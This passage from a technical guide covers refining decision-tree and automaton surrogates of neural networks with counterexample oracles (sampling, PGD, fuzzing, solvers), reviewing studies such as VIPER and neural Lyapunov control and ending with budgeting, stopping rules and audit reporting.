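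Their experiments support the distinction between small and large models. The corrective weights improved linear regression on data that no straight line fits. For image-classifying neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, they made no difference or slightly worsened the results. Their explanation is that a large network overfits its training data, and this error partly cancels the bias from choosing unusual inputs. That may be incomplete, because Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, found no gain from the correction even for a type of network that overfits little.

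*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) argues that the effect of biased sampling depends on whether the model class is well specified, meaning that it can represent the truth. In its illustration, biased sampling does not harm a well-specified model but makes a misspecified one generalize much worse. None of these experiments used trees, but a ten-leaf tree is probably closer to linear regression than to a large network, since moving one split changes the output over a large part of the domain.

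Full reweighting isn't always desirable. It gives the pocket 2% of the influence, so a surrogate with one split will never correct its errors there, however many counterexamples the oracle finds. If those errors could do harm, the user can instead give the counterexamples a fixed share of the total weight. A share of 5% limits the loss of fidelity to about 5.3 points. If a longer surrogate is acceptable, allowing two more splits is better than either weighting.

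### Weighting by how much a decision matters

Some training schemes depart from the reference distribution on purpose. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which extracts decision trees from networks that play games or control machines. VIPER needs an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the future reward if the network takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. It works as follows:

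1. Let the network play, and record each state it visits together with the action it chooses.
2. Resample the recorded states with probability proportional to the gap between the network's value for the state and the value of the worst action there.
3. Fit a tree to the resampled states with CART.
4. Let the tree play. Label the states it visits with the network's actions, add them to the data, and return to step 2.
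5. After the last round, return the best tree from all the rounds.

Step 2 gives little weight to states where any action would do. Step 5 is also a sensible defence against the alternation in the threshold example, if the user compares the versions on fresh reference inputs.

A small constructed problem shows why plain agreement can mislead. A player moves along a row of states, with the largest reward, $T$, just off the row near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The network goes left and turns off the row to collect $T$. A surrogate that always goes left matches the network in all but one state on its path, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. One that always goes right earns nearly $T$, even though it disagrees with the network almost everywhere.

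In the main comparison, the researchers extracted trees from a network that plays the video game Pong perfectly. The trees received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games each. The baseline was DAgger, which also trains on states that the tree visits but gives them equal weight. The researchers varied the trees' maximum depth from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

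| Score in Pong (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

At a perfect score, the weighted tree was about a tenth the size of the DAgger tree. Checking how far an input could move before the tree's action changed took under 3 seconds per state for the weighted tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree.

Later studies mostly failed to reproduce this advantage. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) compared the two schemes on the original Atari version of Pong and found that trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well. They suggest that their result may differ because their value estimates were poorer, or because their trees could compare two features in one question and had a limit on leaves instead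 of depth. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), trees of depth 8 balanced a pole for 480 steps out of 500 with VIPER's weighting and 476 without it. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), a search over settings selected the weighting for three of six tasks.

The largest comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), is somewhat more favourable to the weighted scheme. It covered about 40,000 small extracted policies, and the weighted scheme did best on average on Atari games. The choice of weights can clearly change a tree, but it is not reasonable to expect a tenfold reduction in size.

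The source of the states has a more consistent effect. In the 2025 comparison, training on states that the surrogate visits worked better than training only on states that the network visits, both on classic control problems and on simulated robots. In a spacecraft-landing task, Garrido-Merchán found that rule lists trained only on the network's states agreed with the network more often as their thresholds became finer, yet crashed at every setting, with average scores between −467 and −240. Training on the surrogate's own states raised the score to 155 at the finest setting, compared with 221 for the network. Small errors had been taking the surrogate into states missing from its training data.

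These scores measure how well the surrogate performs when it replaces the network. An auditor who only wants to understand the network has less reason to use this distribution, because the network may never visit the states that a poorly performing tree reaches.

### Similar or varied counterexamples

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) compared several samplers on the same neural network, which detects cars in road scenes. A counterexample was an image that the detector got wrong, since the study had no surrogate. The researchers trained the detector on 1,500 computer-generated images, added 750 counterexamples from one sampler, and retrained it.

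They then tested the detectors on new counterexamples from all the samplers combined. The original detector found 76% of the cars, a measure called recall. Adding counterexamples from uniform random sampling, from a sequence that spreads its points evenly, or from random sampling with a minimum distance between finds raised recall to 88%. Adding counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling, which keeps adjusting its distribution towards earlier finds, raised it only to 79%. That detector's precision, the share of its detections that were real cars, was about as high as the others'. Each detector received the same number of counterexamples, so the choice of sampler changed the kind of error that remained.

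A second experiment tested whether large numbers of counterexamples harm ordinary performance. Over three cycles, the researchers tried adding counterexamples at ratios of 8% to 50% of the training set. Precision and recall on the original test images started at about 98% and never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points, as we would expect from the mixture loss if the model has plenty of capacity. Performance on earlier counterexamples held up less well. On the first cycle's counterexamples, the best detector from the second cycle had a precision of 86%, but those from the third had between 71% and 84%.

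The way an oracle presents counterexamples can also matter. For regular expressions, Liu and colleagues compared individual strings with clusters, which are patterns that each stand for many strings with the same error. One cluster, for example, represents "S2#run", "S8#run" and the other eight strings of that form. On simple expressions of medium difficulty, the language model succeeded on 85.7% of tasks with clusters and 47.6% with individual strings. On the hardest group of more realistic expressions, the rates were 77.8% and 61.1%. Each figure comes from one run on each of about 20 expressions. A cluster also carries more information than a string, so the gain isn't purely due to better selection. For a tree, the equivalent would be to give the learner a whole region of disagreement, such as the flat-sided regions that a solver can extract, instead of a single point.

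### Errors outside the input domain

Reweighting can't correct for inputs that the oracle never tries. The previous section mentioned a proposal to restrict the domain to permitted patterns, so that a network's arbitrary outputs on other inputs don't distort the surrogate. Da Silva and Yovine measured what such a restriction can hide.

Da Silva and Yovine started from VPL\*, a method for extracting grammars of nested languages, such as balanced parentheses, from recurrent networks. Its oracle searched through the network's hidden states. They replaced this search with random sampling, so the method also works on transformers.

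VPL\* represents a balanced string as a tree, in which each opening parenthesis is a node with its matching closing parenthesis attached. The learner builds a tree automaton, which assigns a state to every subtree, from the leaves up. To do this, it also queries malformed trees, many of which represent unbalanced strings. The original method rejects all malformed trees without running the network. The new version runs the network whenever the string is unbalanced.

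On a transformer trained to recognize balanced parentheses, the restricted learner stopped after 136 queries with a two-state automaton. A reader would conclude from it that the transformer rejects unbalanced strings. When unbalanced strings were allowed, the learner made 13,594 queries and built 53 states. The transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unbalanced strings, some with too many opening parentheses and some with too many closing ones. That share isn't an error rate, because the learner queried only the strings it needed, but a single accepted string proves the two-state automaton wrong outside the restricted domain.

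The extracted grammar still accepted the same balanced strings in both cases. The conversion from automaton to grammar uses only transitions in which an opening parenthesis has its matching closing parenthesis attached. Every balanced string becomes a well-formed tree, which never leads to the extra states, because those record how the transformer treats unbalanced strings. The grammar grew from 2 rules to 259, but most of the new rules were duplicates or could never apply. Da Silva and Yovine checked the agreement on random samples but have not proved that it always holds.

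A grammar of this type can describe only balanced strings, so more sampling cannot make it show these errors. The larger automaton can represent them, though a short list of accepted strings would again be easier to read. The extra queries do little harm when the network behaves as intended. On 15 artificial targets that accept only well-formed strings, the learner queried 24,228 ill-formed strings. The targets rejected them all, and the automata stayed the same size.

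### Recognizing each oracle's distortion

The most informative measurements are fidelity on fresh reference inputs, agreement on stored counterexamples, and the share of reference inputs that reach each leaf. In the threshold example, the jump raises agreement on the counterexamples from 0% to 100% but lowers fidelity by 38 points. This combination is the clearest sign that the oracle has too much influence.

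Searches that use their earlier results tend to need more correction. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks. According to the paper, samplers that use earlier results are efficient at finding similar counterexamples, while those that don't are suited to finding varied ones.

Coverage guidance adds a bias towards unrealistic inputs. Across eight networks in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), invalid test inputs achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. *D-Score* (2023) cites evaluations in which higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a more skewed mix of predicted classes.

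Refining a surrogate on one oracle's counterexamples doesn't necessarily fix the errors another oracle would find. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that retraining networks on inputs from gradient search did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found. So when a refined surrogate agrees closely with the network on new counterexamples from the same oracle, that is weak evidence about other kinds of error.

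| Oracle | Distortion to expect in a small tree | How it shows in measurements | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Detailed rules for common inputs, and coarse or missing rules for rare groups | High overall fidelity, but low fidelity in leaves that few inputs reach | Sample every leaf, then weight each leaf by its share of the reference distribution |
| Gradient search | Splits crowded around a few stretches of the decision boundary | Near-identical counterexamples with small margins; fidelity falls as agreement on them rises | Require a minimum margin, keep one or two counterexamples per leaf, and reweight |
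| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Branches for unrealistic variants of the seed inputs | New leaves that almost no stored records reach; errors persist in groups without seeds | Restrict the mutations, take seeds from every leaf, and remove branches that only implausible inputs reach |
| SMT or MILP solver | Branches for extreme combinations at the edges of the domain | Many rounds and new leaves with almost no change in fidelity | Add plausibility constraints, ask for the disagreement nearest a stored record, and weight each region by its reference share |

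## Combining oracles, budgeting and stopping

Some networks need no oracle, but most refinement loops should use more than one, because each oracle misses errors that another would find. Random sampling should come before the solver, since a single solver call can take as long as hundreds of thousands of queries, and a few dozen random draws may find the same error.

### Networks that convert exactly into a tree

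A ReLU network that picks the class with the highest score is equivalent to some decision tree, and for a small network an algorithm can write that tree down. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, build it from the root:

1. Look for a ReLU that is on for some inputs reaching the node and off for others. If there is one, split the node on the sign of the value inside that ReLU.
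2. If there is none, the scores are linear in the inputs. If different classes win in different parts of the node's region, split on which of two scores is higher.
3. If only one class can win, make the node a leaf.

A linear program checks whether any input can reach a branch, and the algorithm drops the branches that no input reaches.

In the running example, the procedure's first question is whether $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.9, and it ends with three questions. These simplify to two, whether $x_1 > 0.5$ and whether $19x_1 + 20x_2 < 37.5$, and the network outputs class 1 exactly when both hold. The ten-dimensional version also needs only two questions.

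Chang and colleagues converted neural networks into trees for two control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill (two inputs) and balancing a pole on a cart (four inputs). Each conversion took less than a minute. Using the tree instead of the network made verifying the controller's behaviour up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole.

The method suits only small networks with few inputs. For $d$ inputs, $L$ layers and a maximum width of $w$, the bound on the tree's size grows roughly as $w^{dL}$, so doubling the number of inputs squares this term. The tree's questions also compare weighted sums of the inputs with a threshold, and such sums are hard to read with 20 features. But even an unreadable exact tree can serve as a complete oracle for a readable one. The two trees disagree exactly when a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other that has a different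 class, and a small linear program can check each pair for overlap. If the readable tree has 10 leaves and the exact tree has 1,000, this takes at most 10,000 linear programs.

The other case that needs no search is a domain small enough to enumerate, such as the 360 sentences in the language-model experiment described earlier.

### Choosing by access, size, surrogate and goal

For all other networks, the choice depends on what access the user has, how large the network is, whether the surrogate is differentiable, and what the user wants to claim about it. The table covers these questions in order.

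| Question | Answer | Recommended oracle | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Outputs only | Random sampling, then mutation guided by outputs | Neither needs gradients or weights. |
| Access | Gradients, but no exact encoding for a solver | Random sampling, then PGD | Gradients speed up the search, but a proof is out of reach. |
| Access | All weights of a ReLU network | Any of the four | The network's size decides whether a solver is practical. |
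| Size | A solver finishes a typical leaf within minutes | Solver from the early rounds | It finds rare errors and proves agreement leaf by leaf. |
| Size | A solver times out on a typical leaf | PGD or mutation in the loop, solver at the end on the most important leaves | Repeated timeouts would use up the budget. |
| Surrogate | Differentiable | PGD on an objective that includes both models | Both gradients help to separate the outputs. |
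| Surrogate | Tree or rule list | PGD on the network inside each leaf or rule | The surrogate's answer is constant there. |
| Surrogate | Automaton | Tests built from the automaton's states, plus random strings | Random strings alone rarely reach some states. |
| Goal | High average fidelity | Random sampling from the reference distribution | It finds common errors first and also measures fidelity. |
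| Goal | Few serious errors anywhere | Sampling, then PGD or mutation, then a solver if possible | Rare errors hardly affect a random sample. |
| Goal | Proof | A solver that finishes on every leaf | No other oracle in the table can rule out a disagreement. |

A ten-minute trial on one leaf is the best guide to solver time. Sampling is usually enough for average fidelity, even when the user has full access to a small network. If the user needs a proof and the solver times out, they have to narrow the claim, for example by requiring agreement only above a minimum margin or only in certain leaves.

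### The cost of a useful counterexample

When several oracles are available, the user can compare them by what each useful counterexample costs. Let $c$ be the cost of one attempt, $p$ the probability that it finds a counterexample, and $u$ the share of counterexamples that are not duplicates. An attempt yields a useful counterexample with probability $pu$, so the average cost of one is

$$\frac{c}{p\,u}.$$

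An attempt may be one random draw, one PGD run or one solver call. The user has to decide what counts as a duplicate, for instance a counterexample in the same leaf as an earlier one and within a set distance of it.

The next table uses invented figures to show the arithmetic. They are based on a query taking one millisecond, a PGD run taking 50 steps of three milliseconds each, a mutation run trying 2,000 mutants, and a solver call taking five minutes.

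| Oracle | Cost per attempt | $p$ and $u$ early in the loop | Cost per useful counterexample | $p$ and $u$ late in the loop | Cost per useful counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.001 s | 5%, 0.9 | 0.02 s | 0.001%, 0.9 | 111 s |
| PGD run | 0.15 s | 60%, 0.3 | 0.8 s | 2%, 0.3 | 25 s |
| Mutation run | 2 s | 80%, 0.5 | 5 s | 4%, 0.5 | 100 s |
| Solver call | 300 s | 90%, 0.8 | 417 s | 50%, 0.8 | 750 s |

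Early on, sampling finds counterexamples with by far the least compute, although a single draw rarely succeeds. Later, PGD needs the least compute, even though 70% of the counterexamples it finds are duplicates.

Suppose the user has three hours, or 10,800 seconds, to refine a ten-leaf tree. The user first reserves time for the final checks, with a total of 3,000 seconds for one solver call on each leaf and 35 seconds for 35,000 fresh random draws. That leaves 7,765 seconds for the search, ignoring the time needed to refit the tree. Sampling finds 30 useful counterexamples in under a second, and PGD finds another 40 in 1,000 seconds. The solver finds about nine more in the remaining time, for a total of 79. If the user ran only the solver and it kept its early rate throughout, it would find about 18.

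A ten-leaf tree will probably stop improving long before it has 79 counterexamples, in which case the time is better spent on proofs. The formula does not include the value of these proofs. A solver call that finds no counterexample may still prove that the tree and the network agree in a leaf, whereas a failed PGD run yields very little. Failed random draws also help estimate fidelity.

Both $p$ and $u$ fall as the surrogate improves, so the user should re-estimate them from recent attempts. A simple rule is to switch oracles once the current one has run without success for as long as the next one is expected to take to find a useful counterexample. With the late figures above, the sampler would stop after 25 seconds, or 25,000 draws. Under this rule, the search takes on average at most about twice as long as it would have with the better of the two oracles.

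### The cascade

These costs suggest running the cheap oracles first in every round:

1. Run the corrected surrogate on all stored counterexamples, to check that the correction worked and did not undo an earlier one.
2. Draw random inputs, first from the reference distribution and then inside each leaf.
3. If sampling finds nothing, run PGD from stored and random starting points. Use mutation if gradients are unavailable or vanish.
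4. If that finds nothing either, call a solver on every leaf that has changed since its last proof.
5. Pass any real counterexample to the learner, then return to step 1.

Returning to step 1 matters because a correction can introduce large new errors, as the crude correction did in the running example, and sampling finds these with little compute.

The ten-dimensional example is an exception to this order, because sampling and PGD would use up their allowances before the loop reached the solver. A short solver trial before the first round would show this.

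### Evidence from learning controllers

Control engineers have tested parts of this cascade in a similar loop, which trains a neural network to control a machine rather than extracting a surrogate. The learner also trains a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the machine. The number must be zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If these conditions hold throughout a suitable region, the controller always brings the machine from there to the target state. A counterexample is a state that violates one of the conditions.

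Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, called a MILP solver in every round. Training took up to three hours for a pendulum with two state variables, a day for a simplified drone with six, and three days for a full drone model with twelve.

Dai and colleagues also compared two ways of using the solver's answers. One added the counterexamples to a training set, as most refinement loops do. The other adjusted both networks directly to reduce the largest violation. On smaller regions, the training-set method took 8 seconds for the pendulum and the direct method took 224, but for the full drone the training-set method had not succeeded after five days, while the direct method took 66 hours. They suspect that the learner overfitted to a few counterexamples and caused violations elsewhere, but they call the comparison inconclusive.

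*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) used PGD during training and called a MILP solver only after a set number of updates. Each update used a random selection of stored states, the latest PGD counterexamples, and every counterexample the solver had found. The stored states included ordinary random ones so that the counterexamples would not distort the networks elsewhere. Reweighting serves a similar purpose in a surrogate refinement loop.

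On the pendulum, this combination took 8.1 seconds on average and succeeded in every run. With the solver alone, training took over 300 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs. On a task in which a vehicle follows a path, the combination took 9.8 seconds and again succeeded in every run, while the solver alone took over 550 seconds and succeeded in 10% of runs. The combination also certified larger regions. Counting failed runs as zero, the average area was 61 compared with 42 for the pendulum, and 8 compared with 1.1 for the vehicle.

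This is good evidence for putting PGD before a solver, but speed may not be the only reason for the gain. PGD also supplies many counterexamples at every update, which helps a flexible neural network more than a ten-leaf tree.

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) removed the solver from training. They trained on PGD counterexamples, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN several times to search for the largest region that would pass. In the table, the certified region lies inside the box, and the time covers verification but not training.

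| System | Dimensions | Box searched (± for each variable) | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state known | 2 | 12, 12 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 3, 3 | 39 s |
| Simplified drone, full state known | 6 | 0.75, 0.75, π/2, 4, 4, 3 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 0.4π, 0.4π, 0.1π, 0.1π | 94 s |
| Simplified drone with a distance sensor | 8 | 0.1, 0.2π, 0.2, 0.2π, 0.05, 0.1π, 0.1, 0.1π | 8.9 hours |

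Yang and colleagues plot the certified regions but don't report their sizes. For the first two systems, their regions contain those of all the earlier methods they compared, including Wu and colleagues' method.

However, besides changing the oracle, Yang and colleagues stopped requiring the conditions to hold outside the region they wanted to certify, and they penalized large weights to make verification easier. Under the older requirement, PGD kept finding counterexamples for both drone tasks, so verification was impossible. PGD was enough during training only because the learner could eventually remove all the errors PGD found. A small tree often can't remove them all, so its user should expect the first solver pass to find more errors and budget for several passes.

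*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a wider choice of searches that take little compute: PGD, a generator network, and a particle swarm. A particle swarm moves many candidate points through the domain, each drawn towards the best point it has found and the best point any of them has found. The swarm needs no gradients, so it still works where they vanish. The loop retrains on the counterexamples until the searches find no more, then calls an SMT solver.

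Hu and colleagues used PGD alone in two of their three examples and PGD with a swarm of 1,000 particles in the third. All three controllers passed verification, but the paper gives no running times and doesn't compare the searches, so it doesn't show whether the swarm helped. Hu and colleagues also placed 30% of the starting points near a boundary where the solver was likely to fail. A surrogate loop could do the equivalent by starting more PGD runs in leaves where the solver has timed out.

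None of these controller studies includes coverage-guided fuzzing, so they don't test the whole cascade.

### Running an attack before each verifier call

Fast attacks can also save time inside a verifier. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds on a tool that merges neurons to obtain a smaller network. The merging is conservative, so if the smaller network has no counterexample, neither does the original. If the smaller network does have one, the tool checks it on the original and undoes some of the merging if it is not a counterexample there. The existing tool called a verifier on every merged network, whereas *CLEVEREST* runs PGD first and calls the verifier only when PGD finds nothing.

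They tested the change on 90 queries about 45 collision avoidance networks, with a three-hour limit per query. Running PGD first reduced the average number of verifier calls per query from 2.49 to 1.00, and the number of solved queries rose from 55 to 62. The original tool, which also merged neurons less carefully, solved 41. An attack took 0.26 seconds on average, compared with about 1,007 seconds for a verifier call.

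The properties held in all 90 cases, so every query needed at least one verifier call. The gain was much larger on 900 robustness queries, most of which had counterexamples. On the queries that both versions solved, running PGD first was about 30 times faster on average. Similarly, attacks should save the most time in a refinement loop while the surrogate still has many errors.

### When to stop and what to claim

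A loop meant to produce a proof can stop when the solver has finished every leaf. Most other loops need a numerical rule, because a small tree may never match the network everywhere. One reasonable rule is to stop when fidelity on fresh reference inputs has risen by less than half a percentage point over five rounds. With 35,000 inputs and a fidelity of 97%, the standard error is about 0.09 points, so a half-point change is easy to detect.

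The last surrogate may not be the best, as the alternating threshold in the previous section showed. The user should keep every version and compare them on a separate sample. The final fidelity figure should come from another sample, because the chosen version may have scored highest partly by luck.

What the user can claim depends on which oracle found nothing. The wording below uses invented figures.

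| Result | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Sampling found nothing | "The models agreed on all 3,000 fresh inputs from the reference distribution. With 95% confidence, they disagree on less than 0.1% of such inputs." |
| PGD found nothing | "PGD found no disagreement in 200 runs of 50 steps, 20 in each leaf. This puts no limit on the number or size of any disagreements that remain." |
| Fuzzing found nothing | "None of 200,000 variants of 500 stored records produced a disagreement. Each variant changed numerical features by at most 10%." |
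| A solver finished every leaf | "In exact arithmetic, the models choose the same class on every input in the domain where the network's margin is at least 0.5." |
| A solver finished some leaves | "A solver proved agreement in eight of ten leaves, which receive 97% of reference inputs. It timed out in the other two, where agreement is unproved." |

Phrases such as "the surrogate passed adversarial testing" are too vague because they don't specify how much effort went into searching for counterexamples. Calling a surrogate "verified" is misleading if the solver timed out on even one leaf, unless the claim names the leaves it covers.

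### The final audit

Before anyone relies on the surrogate, it should be tested with an oracle that was not used in the loop. In the experiments on recurrent networks, model-guided testing quickly refuted automata that other oracles had accepted. If the loop used sampling and PGD, this test could use a solver or fuzzing. If the loop used all four, a second, independently written verifier is a good choice.

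Proofs also need an audit, because a solver can work properly but check the wrong domain. Yang and colleagues found this kind of error in the code that Wu and colleagues had used to certify a drone controller with six state variables. The check was supposed to skip only a tiny cube around the target, where all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value, but it skipped every state in which any one of them was below 0.1. If each variable ranges from −1 to 1, the check covered only $0.9^6$, or about 53%, of the domain. Training with the corrected code did not succeed on this task. An audit that sampled uniformly from the domain defined in the paper would have drawn nearly half of its samples from the part the check missed.

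Zhao and colleagues found that the verifier in the original tool reported no counterexample for 28 merged networks that did have one, apparently because the networks contained both very small and very large weights. PGD found counterexamples that the verifier had missed. A quick attack is therefore worth running even on leaves where a solver has reported a proof.

Whichever oracle is used for the audit, the user should also draw random inputs that the learner has never used. A single check at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$ takes 2,996 draws. If the audit finds a serious error, the loop must resume, and the corrected surrogate needs another audit with new draws. To allow for repeated audits, the user can apply the halving scheme from the section on random sampling, which takes 3,689 draws for the first audit and 4,383 for the second. For a small tree with known disagreements, the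 user should instead use the draws to estimate fidelity, overall and in each leaf, and use the independent oracle to look for the most serious remaining errors.

The written account of the surrogate should include:

- the input domain, with any plausibility constraints, and the reference distribution
- the measure of disagreement, with its tolerance or minimum margin
- the settings, random seeds, number of attempts and number of useful counterexamples for each oracle
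- the total budget and the reason the loop stopped
- every timeout or "unknown" result, with the leaf where it occurred and the share of reference inputs that reach that leaf
- the rule for choosing the final version
- the audit oracle, its sample size and every disagreement it found
- the software versions and numerical precision.

Publishing the remaining counterexamples as a file is also useful, since anyone with access to the network can check each one with a single query.
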